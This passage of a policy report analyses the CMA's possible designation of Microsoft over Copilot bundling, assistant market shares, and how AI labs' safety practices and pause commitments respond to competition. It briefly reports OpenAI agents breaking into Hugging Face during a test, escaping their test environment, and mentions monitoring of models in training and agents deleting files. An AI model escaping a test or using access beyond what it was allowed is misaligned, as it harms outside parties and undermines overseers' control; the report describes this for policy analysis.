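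It would be hard to set the price of a suite without Copilot Chat, because Copilot Chat has no separate price. Teams did, so the Commission could compare that price with the gap between the prices of suites with and without Teams. If Microsoft valued Copilot Chat at nothing, the two suites would cost the same and the smaller one would probably sell as badly as Windows XP N. The CMA might instead estimate what it costs Microsoft to answer a typical user's questions, but usage caps keep that figure low for most employees. A discount of 50p per user per month would save the engineering firm £150 a month, barely enough for a handful of subscriptions to another assistant.

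The parties also disagree about whether Microsoft's power will last. Microsoft said that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and Gemini more than 900 million monthly ones, which it considered inconsistent with entrenched power. The anonymous provider cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365 has 77% of the market for online productivity software sold to businesses, and said that 98% of English councils use Microsoft's products as standard. These figures are compatible, because Microsoft's describe assistants and the provider's describe the office suite. Neither set measures whether power over the suite carries over to the assistant, which is what matters here.

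Whether power carries over also depends on how the CMA groups Microsoft's products. It has suggested treating Microsoft's five kinds of business software as a single activity because organisations use them together. Microsoft objects that the products are distinct and have different competitors, such as Google Workspace for documents and Linux for servers. Grouping them would let the CMA count the connections between products, which makers of rival assistants complain about, as part of Microsoft's strength. If it had to assess each product separately, the CMA could still designate the office suite, where Microsoft looks strongest, but might find it harder to make rules about the security software that controls which assistants can open which files.

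The anonymous provider also wanted the definition widened to cover any Microsoft AI that reads a firm's work data, wherever people use it. The CMA's description covers Copilot inside Word, Outlook and other applications and in the separate Copilot app, but an agent that works through an employee's email overnight may have no screen of its own. The worry is reasonable given how often Microsoft moved Copilot's features around in 2026.

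The provider also urged the CMA not to rely on voluntary commitments, and pointed to the €561 million fine for the missing browser screens. But Microsoft was fined for breaching legally binding commitments, so the case casts doubt on monitoring more than on using commitments instead of orders. The Teams commitments have no legal force in Britain, although Microsoft applies them worldwide.

The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027 whether to designate Microsoft. It designated Google's search business in October 2025, imposed the first requirements eight months later and was still consulting on the choice screen after eleven months. At that pace, rules for Microsoft would arrive between autumn 2027 and early 2028, though they could come sooner because the CMA can draft requirements while it is still deciding on designation. The engineering firm will probably renew its Microsoft subscription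 at least once before any of these rules apply.

### Cloud services

Cloud services matter to assistants because AI labs rent computing power from the same few companies that sell assistants and office software. The CMA's cloud market inquiry concluded in July 2025 that Microsoft's licensing terms for running its software on rival clouds were harming competition. One remedy it considered would require Microsoft to charge fair and non-discriminatory prices whichever cloud a customer uses.

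In March 2026 the CMA decided not to investigate Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds for strategic market status for now. It announced the business software case instead, which it opened in May. The law firm Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon had offered to act on their fees for moving data out of their clouds and on how well their services work with others. By October the CMA thought more could be done. On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about the systems that control who can sign in and a widely used tool for running software across many machines, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

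Microsoft rejects the inquiry's conclusions about its licences. It says the CMA stopped gathering information in 2024 and that the market has changed since, with Google's cloud revenue growing by 63% in the year to early 2026. That growth does not rule out harm, since Google might have grown faster without the licences. The Open Cloud Coalition, which supports designation, cites an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that the licensing practices cost the British public sector about £60 million a year.

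The measures would affect assistants only indirectly. Lower fees would make it cheaper for a company to copy its files from Microsoft's cloud to another, where it might run an agent built on a different lab's model. None of the measures would take an assistant out of a package or change a default.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the commission was asking Microsoft's rivals about cloud licences and the bundling of AI, security and identity software into Windows and Office. The investigation could lead to a tying claim like the one the Justice Department dropped in 2001.

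### Consumer cases

The CMA's case about Microsoft adding Copilot to its consumer plans at a higher price also concerns a bundled assistant, but the issue is whether customers received clear information about their options before their subscriptions renewed, not tying. The CMA has made no finding, according to its *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case*. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, as Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* (2026) explains.

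The CMA is asking whether Microsoft misled its customers, whereas an authority in a tying case asks whether combining two products shuts out rivals. Microsoft could satisfy consumer law by writing a clearer email while keeping Copilot in every plan. A company that describes its bundle honestly could still be breaking competition law.

A consumer case can still lead some people to leave a bundle. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over the same changes in October 2025. It alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers they had to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel, without mentioning a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price. According to the regulator, customers could find that plan only by starting to cancel.

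## Where users would go, and whose models they would then use

If a remedy did release users from Copilot, many of them would probably go to ChatGPT. ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users in July 2026, according to internal company data reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026), and has since passed that number, according to *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (The News in Data). But Copilot already runs partly on OpenAI's models, so someone who leaves it for ChatGPT may still be using the same lab's models. The third claim, that released users would move to labs with different safety practices, therefore depends on whose models they used before leaving as well as on where they go.

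### Which assistants people use

Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for the research group Epoch AI in early March 2026, asking which AI services they had used in the past week. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports a February survey that asked American adults which chatbots they ever used. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates of each assistant's share of monthly users worldwide at the end of May.

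| Assistant | Used in the past week, US (Ipsos) | Ever use, US (Pew Research Center) | Share of users worldwide (Tech Newsday) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31% | 44% | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 21% | 24% | 27.7% |
| Copilot | 11% | 17% | – |
| Meta AI | 8% | 14% | under 5% |
| Grok | 5% | 8% | under 5% |
| Claude | 3% | 6% | 10.3% |

Microsoft includes Copilot in Windows and Office, yet about three times as many Americans used ChatGPT as Copilot in a given week. Claude ranks sixth in both American surveys and third in the worldwide estimates.

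The worldwide shares seem to be each assistant's monthly users divided by the sum for all assistants, since ChatGPT's 1.1 billion users are 46.4% of about 2.4 billion. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude counts twice in that sum, so Claude's share can rise without anyone giving up ChatGPT. Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, more than double the hours a year earlier. With growth that fast, where new users start may matter more to the labs than where existing users move.

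Counts of bundled assistants are less reliable than counts of ChatGPT. Google's chief executive said in February that Gemini had passed 750 million monthly users (Fortune, 2026), but Sensor Tower counted 662 million three months later. People may also say they use Gemini when they have only read an AI-written answer in Google Search. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage (March 2026)* (2026) therefore asked users of Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and other bundled services how they had reached those services.

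None of these figures separates work use from personal use. Epoch AI found that half of employed Americans who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Copilot probably does better at work than at home. Pew found that 61% of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT and that the share fell steadily with age, while the share who had used Copilot peaked at 22% among people aged 30 to 49. That pattern would fit many people first using Copilot through an employer, although Gemini use peaks in the same age group.

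Claude may also matter more in offices than you would expect from its 3%. Companies usually advertise against the rivals they expect to lose customers to, and the anonymous provider of AI services told the CMA that Microsoft's marketing presents Copilot's access to work data as an advantage over Claude's business version.

### How many people the Copilot bundle holds

Critics of Copilot often point out that only 3.3% of Microsoft 365 customers pay for it. The figure comes from January 2026, when Microsoft disclosed 15 million paid Copilot seats, or single-employee licences, among 450 million paid Microsoft 365 seats (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats*, 2026).

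Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats and had added more than twice as many in the latest quarter as in the one before. It must therefore have added more than 10 million in three months. Microsoft 365 had 470 million paid seats by October (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*). If Copilot had added no seats since July, about 6.4% of Microsoft 365 seats would now have it. Microsoft gave no new Copilot seat number in October (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*), but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter.

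The 3.3% covers only the paid product. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, points out that the January count left out consumer subscriptions and office workers who use the free Copilot Chat, which would be the main target of any rule against bundling. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how many people such a rule would affect, but it does show that in January few employers thought the extra features were worth paying for.

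Even Copilot's paid seats come partly from bundling. Microsoft's new E7 suite combines Copilot with advanced security software and has sold millions of seats. A company that bought E7 for the security software would presumably still count as a paying Copilot customer.

CPO Magazine's *New Technology, Same Story*, an opinion piece hostile to Microsoft, uses the 3.3% to argue that almost nobody wants to pay for Copilot and that Microsoft is forcing it on customers who can't leave. If almost nobody wants to pay for Copilot, the forcing matters less for rival labs, because an office worker who ignores the Copilot button and opens ChatGPT is using a rival's model despite the bundle.

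Suppose 1,000 office workers use Copilot at the same rate as American adults, so that 110 of them use it in a given week. Suppose also that half of those 110 would prefer another assistant but stay because of the bundle. If a remedy led a fifth of those 55 to switch, 11 would move, or about one worker in 90. Both fractions are guesses, and they are high compared with what the search experiments found for Google.

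ITIF made a related argument in its comments to the CMA, saying that Microsoft has no substantial power over assistants because Copilot competes with Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and others. The usage figures mostly support that description of the present, but they are weaker evidence about the next few years, since Copilot's paid seats doubled in six months and Teams grew even faster early in the pandemic.

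A few decisions by large employers could also move many users. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff, equal to about one in 60 of the paid seats Microsoft reported in July. Volkswagen has announced plans to give it to more than 330,000 employees. A remedy that led one such customer to choose differently would move more people than a choice screen shown to thousands of small firms. But this could take years, because Microsoft's agreements with public bodies typically run for at least three years, according to the anonymous provider.

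### Whose models answer

Microsoft runs Copilot on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and increasingly on its own MAI models. Nadella said in October that 90% of Copilot queries now use "auto mode", which sends each task to the model it rates best for quality, speed and cost, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Most Copilot users therefore don't choose a lab, and Microsoft can change which lab's model answers them without changing anything they see. Nadella did not say what share of queries goes to each lab.

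Nadella says this routing benefits customers, because the labs have to compete for every prompt and nobody is stuck with one model. It also gives Microsoft a good deal of power over the labs. In July, Microsoft told investors that "every model is substitutable" in its system. Its example was Excel, where one of its small MAI models matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks at a much lower cost. Three million people used a similar model in GitHub Copilot in one month. Microsoft aims to match the leading labs' models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost.

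Other bundled assistants depend on fewer labs. Google and Meta run their assistants, Gemini and Meta AI, on their own models. Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that the next generation of Apple's models, including those for a more personal Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models.

| Assistant | Labs behind it | A switch that keeps the user with one of these labs |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Microsoft 365 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | to ChatGPT or Claude |
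| GitHub Copilot | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | to OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code |
| The new Siri | Apple, building on Google's Gemini | to the Gemini app |
| Gemini | Google | to the new Siri |
| Meta AI | Meta | none among the main assistants |

A remedy aimed at Meta or Google would therefore be more likely to change whose models people use than one aimed at Microsoft. The WhatsApp order may move few people, but anyone who leaves Meta AI for one of its main rivals switches to another lab's models.

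Cloud customers can choose their host and their AI lab almost independently. Microsoft's cloud platform for building AI applications offers more than 11,000 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French lab Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. Levi Strauss uses both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models there to run more than 1,000 specialised agents. A company like that could drop one lab and remain Microsoft's customer, or move to Amazon's or Google's cloud and keep using Anthropic's models, which both companies sell alongside their own.

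Microsoft also makes money from some customers who leave. It owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reported a gain of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic investment in the quarter to June 2026. OpenAI is also a large customer of its cloud. If the engineering firm replaced Copilot with ChatGPT, Microsoft would still indirectly receive a little of the firm's money.

### What each lab would gain

Counting only the users who arrive at each lab is misleading, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. An assistant has 100 users and runs half of them on lab A's models and half on lab B's. After a remedy, 10 users leave. Six go to lab A's own assistant, two to lab B's, and two to assistants from other labs.

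Before they left, those 10 people gave Lab A and Lab B each as much business as five full-time users. Lab A loses those five and gains six, for a net gain of one. Lab B loses five and gains two, for a net loss of three, even though two people have signed up for its assistant. Other labs gain two.

If only two in every 100 users leave and they split in the same proportions, every change is a fifth as large. Out of 1,000 users, lab A would gain two and lab B would lose six.

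The same correction applies to the earlier formula, in which a lab gains *N* × *h* × *r* × *d* users, where *d* is the share of released users who choose the lab's own assistant. If the lab's models already did a share *m* of the bundled assistant's work, the lab's net gain is *N* × *h* × *r* × (*d* – *m*). In the example, *d* is 60% for lab A and *m* is 50%, so its net gain is 10% of the released users. If *m* is larger than *d*, the net gain is negative even if the lab wins new customers.

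The result depends heavily on the assumed split. In each case below, 10 of the 100 users leave.

| Who answered before, and where the 10 go | Lab A | Lab B | Host's own lab | Other labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B; 6 to A, 2 to B, 2 elsewhere | +1 | –3 | 0 | +2 |
| Half A, half B; 2 to A, 6 to B, 2 elsewhere | –3 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Half A, half B; 5 to A, 1 to B, 4 elsewhere | 0 | –4 | 0 | +4 |
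| 80% A, 20% B; 6 to A, 2 to B, 2 elsewhere | –2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 40% A, 40% B, 20% host; 6 to A, 2 to B, 2 elsewhere | +2 | –2 | –2 | +2 |

The case where five people go to lab A and one to lab B roughly matches the worldwide shares of ChatGPT and Claude. If Copilot's work were split evenly between the two labs' models, and people left it for the assistants that are most popular worldwide, OpenAI would end up about where it started. For every 10 people who left Copilot, Anthropic would lose four users, mostly to Google. Nobody outside Microsoft can check this without knowing how Copilot's work is divided between the labs. Office customers may also choose Claude more often than consumers do.

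Microsoft's choices could easily outweigh all of this. If Microsoft began sending a fifth of the assistant's questions to its own models, taking them equally from labs A and B, each lab would lose the equivalent of 10 users, compared with four for the worst loss in the table. A later remedy would then also matter more, because people leaving an assistant that runs on Microsoft's models would be changing labs.

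People may also move only some of their questions to another assistant. In the example, 20 people could each move half of their questions instead of 10 people leaving. The effect on the labs would be the same, but nobody would report in a survey that they had stopped using the bundled assistant.

A lab's revenue can rise while its number of users falls. Suppose the host pays a lab a flat £3 a month per user, and a subscription to the lab's own assistant costs £20 a month. In the first case in the table, lab A loses £15 from the host and gains £120 from its six new subscribers. Lab B also loses £15 and gains £40 from two, so it takes in £25 more from fewer users, before the cost of answering their questions. A remedy could therefore help pay for lab B's safety work while reducing the number of people who use its models.

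### What buyers look for

Price matters a great deal to companies that choose a model directly. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The news site The Record covered the findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

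The chairs regard these models as a security risk and want to keep them out of federal contract work, so they had reason to stress how far the trend had gone. Microsoft's revenue from open-source models on its cloud platform also grew tenfold in a year, though that includes models from outside China. These buyers are mostly software teams building a model into their own products. An office that replaces Copilot is instead choosing a finished assistant, and may never learn which models it uses.

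Microsoft makes the same kind of choice on its customers' behalf. When it moved common Excel tasks to its own model, cost was the main advantage it described to investors. Nadella says customers want "quality, latency, cost, and compliance" from a model, and that they now care less about the newest "shiny object" and more about cost, reliability and security. Microsoft sells these things, so his account is not neutral, but it fits what large customers do. NHS England, for example, expanded its use of Copilot after a trial in which staff saved an average of 43 minutes a day.

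Familiarity probably matters most to people who choose for themselves, as it did with search engines. The engineering firm's IT manager may care more about already knowing a supplier's contracts and security settings, which favours keeping Copilot.

Business buyers pay for one kind of safety. Thousands of organisations have bought the E7 suite, which adds controls over who can sign in and what agents can do, and the accounting firm EY has given it to 400,000 employees. These controls protect the customer's own data, whereas a lab's tests of whether a new model could help someone make a weapon mostly protect other people. The engineering firm would get almost none of the benefit from a month of such testing, and it couldn't easily tell if the lab had cut the testing to a week.

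A lab can still win customers through safety work whose results they notice. If an agent deletes a firm's folder of drawings or sends a client the wrong file, the firm has a reason to look for a more reliable one. Work on making agents follow instructions might therefore pay for itself, but labs would need a reason other than customer demand to test for rare and dangerous abilities.

### When safety makes the news

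Some people might still reward a careful lab if they learned about it through a public dispute. Early in 2026, Anthropic fell out with the US Defense Department over its limits on military use of Claude, including for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Epoch AI then surveyed American adults three times in March and April. The share who had used Claude in the past week went from 3.0% to 4.4% and then 4.3%. The overall gain of 1.3 points is roughly 3.5 million people.

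Claude was the only service with a statistically significant rise, but the evidence is thin. Chance alone would produce so strong an upward trend with a probability of 4.5%, according to the test used. The test was only for increases, and one that also allowed for decreases would have given about 9%, which researchers don't usually count as significant. The March survey named ten services, so there was also a fair chance that at least one would appear to rise by luck.

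Even if the rise was real, the surveys don't show what caused it. The first took place in the first week of March, when the dispute was already public, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Claude's use was growing around the world that spring, perhaps because the product had improved. The dispute also concerned a principle that anyone could understand from a headline. People who admired Anthropic for refusing the Defense Department might not notice if a lab shortened its testing.

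The dispute also involved a very large customer that wanted fewer restrictions. A lab that limits how buyers may use its models can gain some consumers and lose a government contract. A remedy that brought the lab more consumers might help it keep its limits, if they replaced the revenue from the contract.

The scandal over Grok, xAI's assistant, is a test in the other direction. Around the turn of the year, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. In an early March survey, 5% of American adults had used Grok in the past week, more than had used Claude, whose developer has a much more cautious reputation. The survey doesn't show how many users Grok had in December, so it may have lost some after the scandal, but not enough to fall behind Claude. Grok is built into the social network X, so some of its users may have stayed for the same reason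 that office workers stay with Copilot.

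## Which safety practices depend on a lab's market position

Switching assistants affects safety only if the labs behind them take different precautions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the newest broad comparison, grades nine labs. The best and worst grades differ a great deal, but the three labs that would attract most people leaving Copilot have similar grades.

### How the labs compare

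The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent each lab a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the labs in six areas using 37 indicators, such as whether independent experts can test a model before its release. The overall grade is an average on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

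The table shows this grade and two of the six areas. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Current harms covers scores on standard safety tests and the lab's record of real incidents. The last column shows whether the lab has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them.

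| Lab | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B– | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | D– | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D– | D | F | C– | No |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D– | D– | F | C– | No |
| xAI | F | D | D– | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | D | F | D– | No |
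| Mistral (France) | F | – | F | F | No |

OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, although one sentence in the Index gives it that grade. The labs' ranking also depends on whether a reader worries more about harm to today's users or about weapons. Meta comes fourth overall, but two Chinese labs score higher on current harms, where a reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

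People who leave Copilot would mostly go to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, whose labs scored between 2.01 and 2.66. Meta scored 1.32, so the gap in scores is wider for people who leave Meta AI for one of those three. People who switch because of the WhatsApp order would therefore mostly end up with better-graded labs. One reviewer accused companies of "safety-washing" for presenting their products as safer than others when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

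The biggest drop would come if firms chose Chinese models for their lower price. None of the three Chinese labs has published a framework, and the institute thinks their grades mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than the labs' own initiative.

The letter grades don't show which practices the world would lose if a particular lab shrank. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives its assistant and a description of how its models should behave. According to two reviewers, OpenAI tests for the widest range of dangers. It also regularly reports malicious uses of its products that it has stopped. Google DeepMind has strong watermarking, which lets others detect that a machine made an image or text. Meta pays outsiders to find flaws, including some that could contribute to a catastrophe. Alibaba discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

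Other practices are not at risk because few or no labs follow them. None of the nine labs ran a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

Microsoft is missing from the Index, which concentrates on labs with the most capable models. Copilot increasingly runs on Microsoft's own models, so readers can't tell from the Index's grades whether a customer who leaves Copilot is moving to a more careful lab. Microsoft did publish a safety framework in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, counted twelve developers with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026.

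### What a grade measures

A high grade doesn't mean that a lab spends heavily on safety, because none of the 37 indicators measures budget or head count. The reviewers mainly see what companies choose to publish, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a lab does little or only discloses little.

xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and answering is itself an indicator, so its silence may explain part of its fall from D to F. The reviewers also had more serious complaints, including the scandal over Grok's sexualised images and the lack of any evidence of a meaningful safety team. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A lab could refuse to do that and still test its models thoroughly.

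A lab can also keep the same grade after giving up a commitment. Anthropic received a C+ in both editions, but between them it withdrew its promise to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

Assessors sometimes disagree about the same document. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, adding a lower set of danger levels that trigger precautions earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in an AI risk newsletter, judged the revision an improvement overall but called its new section on governance thin. The Index's reviewers gave the lab credit for covering more dangers, but one said the lab had in effect cancelled the promises to pause that it made in earlier versions. The analysis mainly compared the new version with the previous one, while the reviewer looked further back.

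Meta also revised its framework in April, calling the new version more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Later that month, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that Meta's safeguards had reduced its new model's catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. The Index's reviewers agreed that the framework was more detailed, but objected that it kept its thresholds secret and gave Meta's board no power over releases. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't check what Meta counts as acceptable.

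There is little evidence on how much money and staff labs devote to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the computing power needed to monitor its models during training and evaluation at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. If those runs used $100 million of computing, monitoring them would cost about $20 million more. That is a large overhead, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on safety overall.

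Even a team's existence can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI says the team remains.

### Four reasons to keep a practice

Whether a practice would survive a change in market share depends on who would object if the lab dropped it.

| Why labs keep the practice | Examples | What a lab risks by dropping it |
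|---|---|---|
| Buyers want it | Protecting customers' data, making agents follow instructions | Losing customers |
| The law requires it | Publishing a safety framework, reporting serious incidents | Fines |
| Lawsuits punish its absence | Protecting children and people at risk of suicide | Damages and bad publicity |
| The lab thinks it right, although others get most of the benefit | Delaying a release, testing for catastrophic misuse, publishing research on controlling AI | Little, unless staff or the press object |

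Safety practices that buyers want are fairly likely to survive a loss of market share. A lab that lost half its office customers would have more reason to protect the remaining customers' files.

Laws also require some safety practices, whether or not customers demand them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to meet those duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices meet both sets of rules.

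A lab's size can still matter under these laws. California's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a lab that shrank far enough would escape them, though OpenAI and Anthropic both earn far more than that. The law also lets a lab weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the value of releasing a model sooner.

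The EU code is less obviously linked to what other labs do. It calls for signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, defined as one that goes beyond best practice, according to an annotated framework from METR (2025). Other signatories might have to lengthen their tests if the leading labs did, and the standard could fall if the leaders all shortened theirs.

xAI shows how much a legal duty can achieve. It published a framework as the American and European deadlines approached, though its grade was getting worse. But the framework doesn't say who has authority to stop a release, so the reviewers considered its thresholds effectively non-binding.

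Lawsuits work best when there is an identifiable victim. The Index cites a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, which alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from ChatGPT over time. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued in October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported. OpenAI says it has strong protections for younger users. If a lab cut its testing from a month to a week and made an epidemic slightly more likely, no family could bring such a case.

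Safety practices that mainly protect people other than the lab and its customers have the weakest commercial support. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a lab £50 million in delayed sales and prevents £200 million of expected harm, only £2 million of which would have fallen on the lab and its customers. The public gains from the test, but the lab loses £48 million. Its managers may still run the test because they believe in it, but they can overrule financial objections more easily when the company has money to spare and no rival is about to overtake it.

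Recent changes to the frameworks fit this account. As legal deadlines approached, five of the nine labs published or updated fuller frameworks. Meanwhile, the Index found, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or cancelled their promises to pause on their own when a model became too dangerous. So the labs did more of what the law required while backing away from a promise that would have cost them sales. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

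However, a promise to pause is weaker evidence than an actual pause, because a lab might drop the promise and still pause when danger arose, or keep the promise and find an excuse not to.

### Three practices that are harder to classify

Publishing safety research may help a lab hire, because researchers like to publish. Suppose a paper costs £1 million in staff time and attracts two scientists whom the lab would otherwise have had to pay £600,000 more each. The lab comes out £200,000 ahead, even if rivals read the paper for free and use everything in it. A lab that was losing customers would probably have more trouble hiring, so it might keep publishing.

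This incentive favours research that impresses other researchers. A paper with a new method for reading a model's internal workings attracts more applicants than a careful account of a safeguard that failed. The Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ and Google DeepMind a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. The reviewers found that none of the three had an explicit strategy, and ranked them above the other labs only for their research and their support for outside researchers.

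OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 more strongly challenges the idea that delays disappear first. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, though its rivals didn't have to pause with it. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. On 18 August, OpenAI was also still holding back its largest planned run. It said that securing its research systems had caused great cost and delay.

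But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. An agent that can escape a test can also damage the lab's own computers, and the lab may have to pay for damage elsewhere. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, alleging inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A lab is therefore more likely to accept a delay when an accident would hurt the lab. The case gives less reason to expect a delay when the danger would fall on strangers, such as when a user could make a weapon with the model's help.

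By September, OpenAI believed that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "Critical" category, and so required stronger safeguards. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update its rules before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached it, the company was still planning the update.

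Governments can give labs a commercial reason to test for catastrophic misuse. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released its model Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. If thorough tests could prevent or shorten a suspension, they might pay for themselves. But a test that reveals a danger also gives the government a reason to act, so the threat of suspension could make a lab less willing to test.

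### What labs allow themselves if a rival is careless

Anthropic's earlier policy was to stop training a model that passed a certain level of ability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this in favour of more flexible responses. An executive told TIME that "unilateral commitments" made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the policy institute GovAI call the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

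In April 2025, OpenAI made some of its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out that line. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers and left it to its product usage rules.

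The current policies differ in how much a careless rival excuses.

| Lab | When it may do less | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another lab releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other lab |
| Google DeepMind | Equally capable public models have few safeguards | None specific to this case; it is one factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
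| Anthropic | It no longer believes it has a significant lead | If comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, publish the comparison and get the approval of the board and the company's trust |

The minimum standard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* depends on the careless lab, although the framework looks the strictest of the three. If that lab blocks 20 of every 100 dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be "more protective". Preventing such a drop would therefore depend mostly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI's managers decide whether that condition is met. The framework also lets OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are good enough, and that passage doesn't require a public announcement.

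Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that the company's own release probably adds little risk if others already offer a similar model with few safeguards. It also says that some protections will protect society only if all relevant companies adopt them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists when the company must delay. Its firmest duties concern models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. It must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider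 pausing in other cases.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July, and some of the changes strengthened outside scrutiny. In April it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in overseeing the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed internal access to the full reports from all ordinary staff to at least 200 employees.

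Anthropic justifies the new approach as an answer to a collective action problem. It argues that if one lab paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. One of the Index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also objected that each lab now has an excuse to relax if the others do, which encourages them all to lower their standards together.

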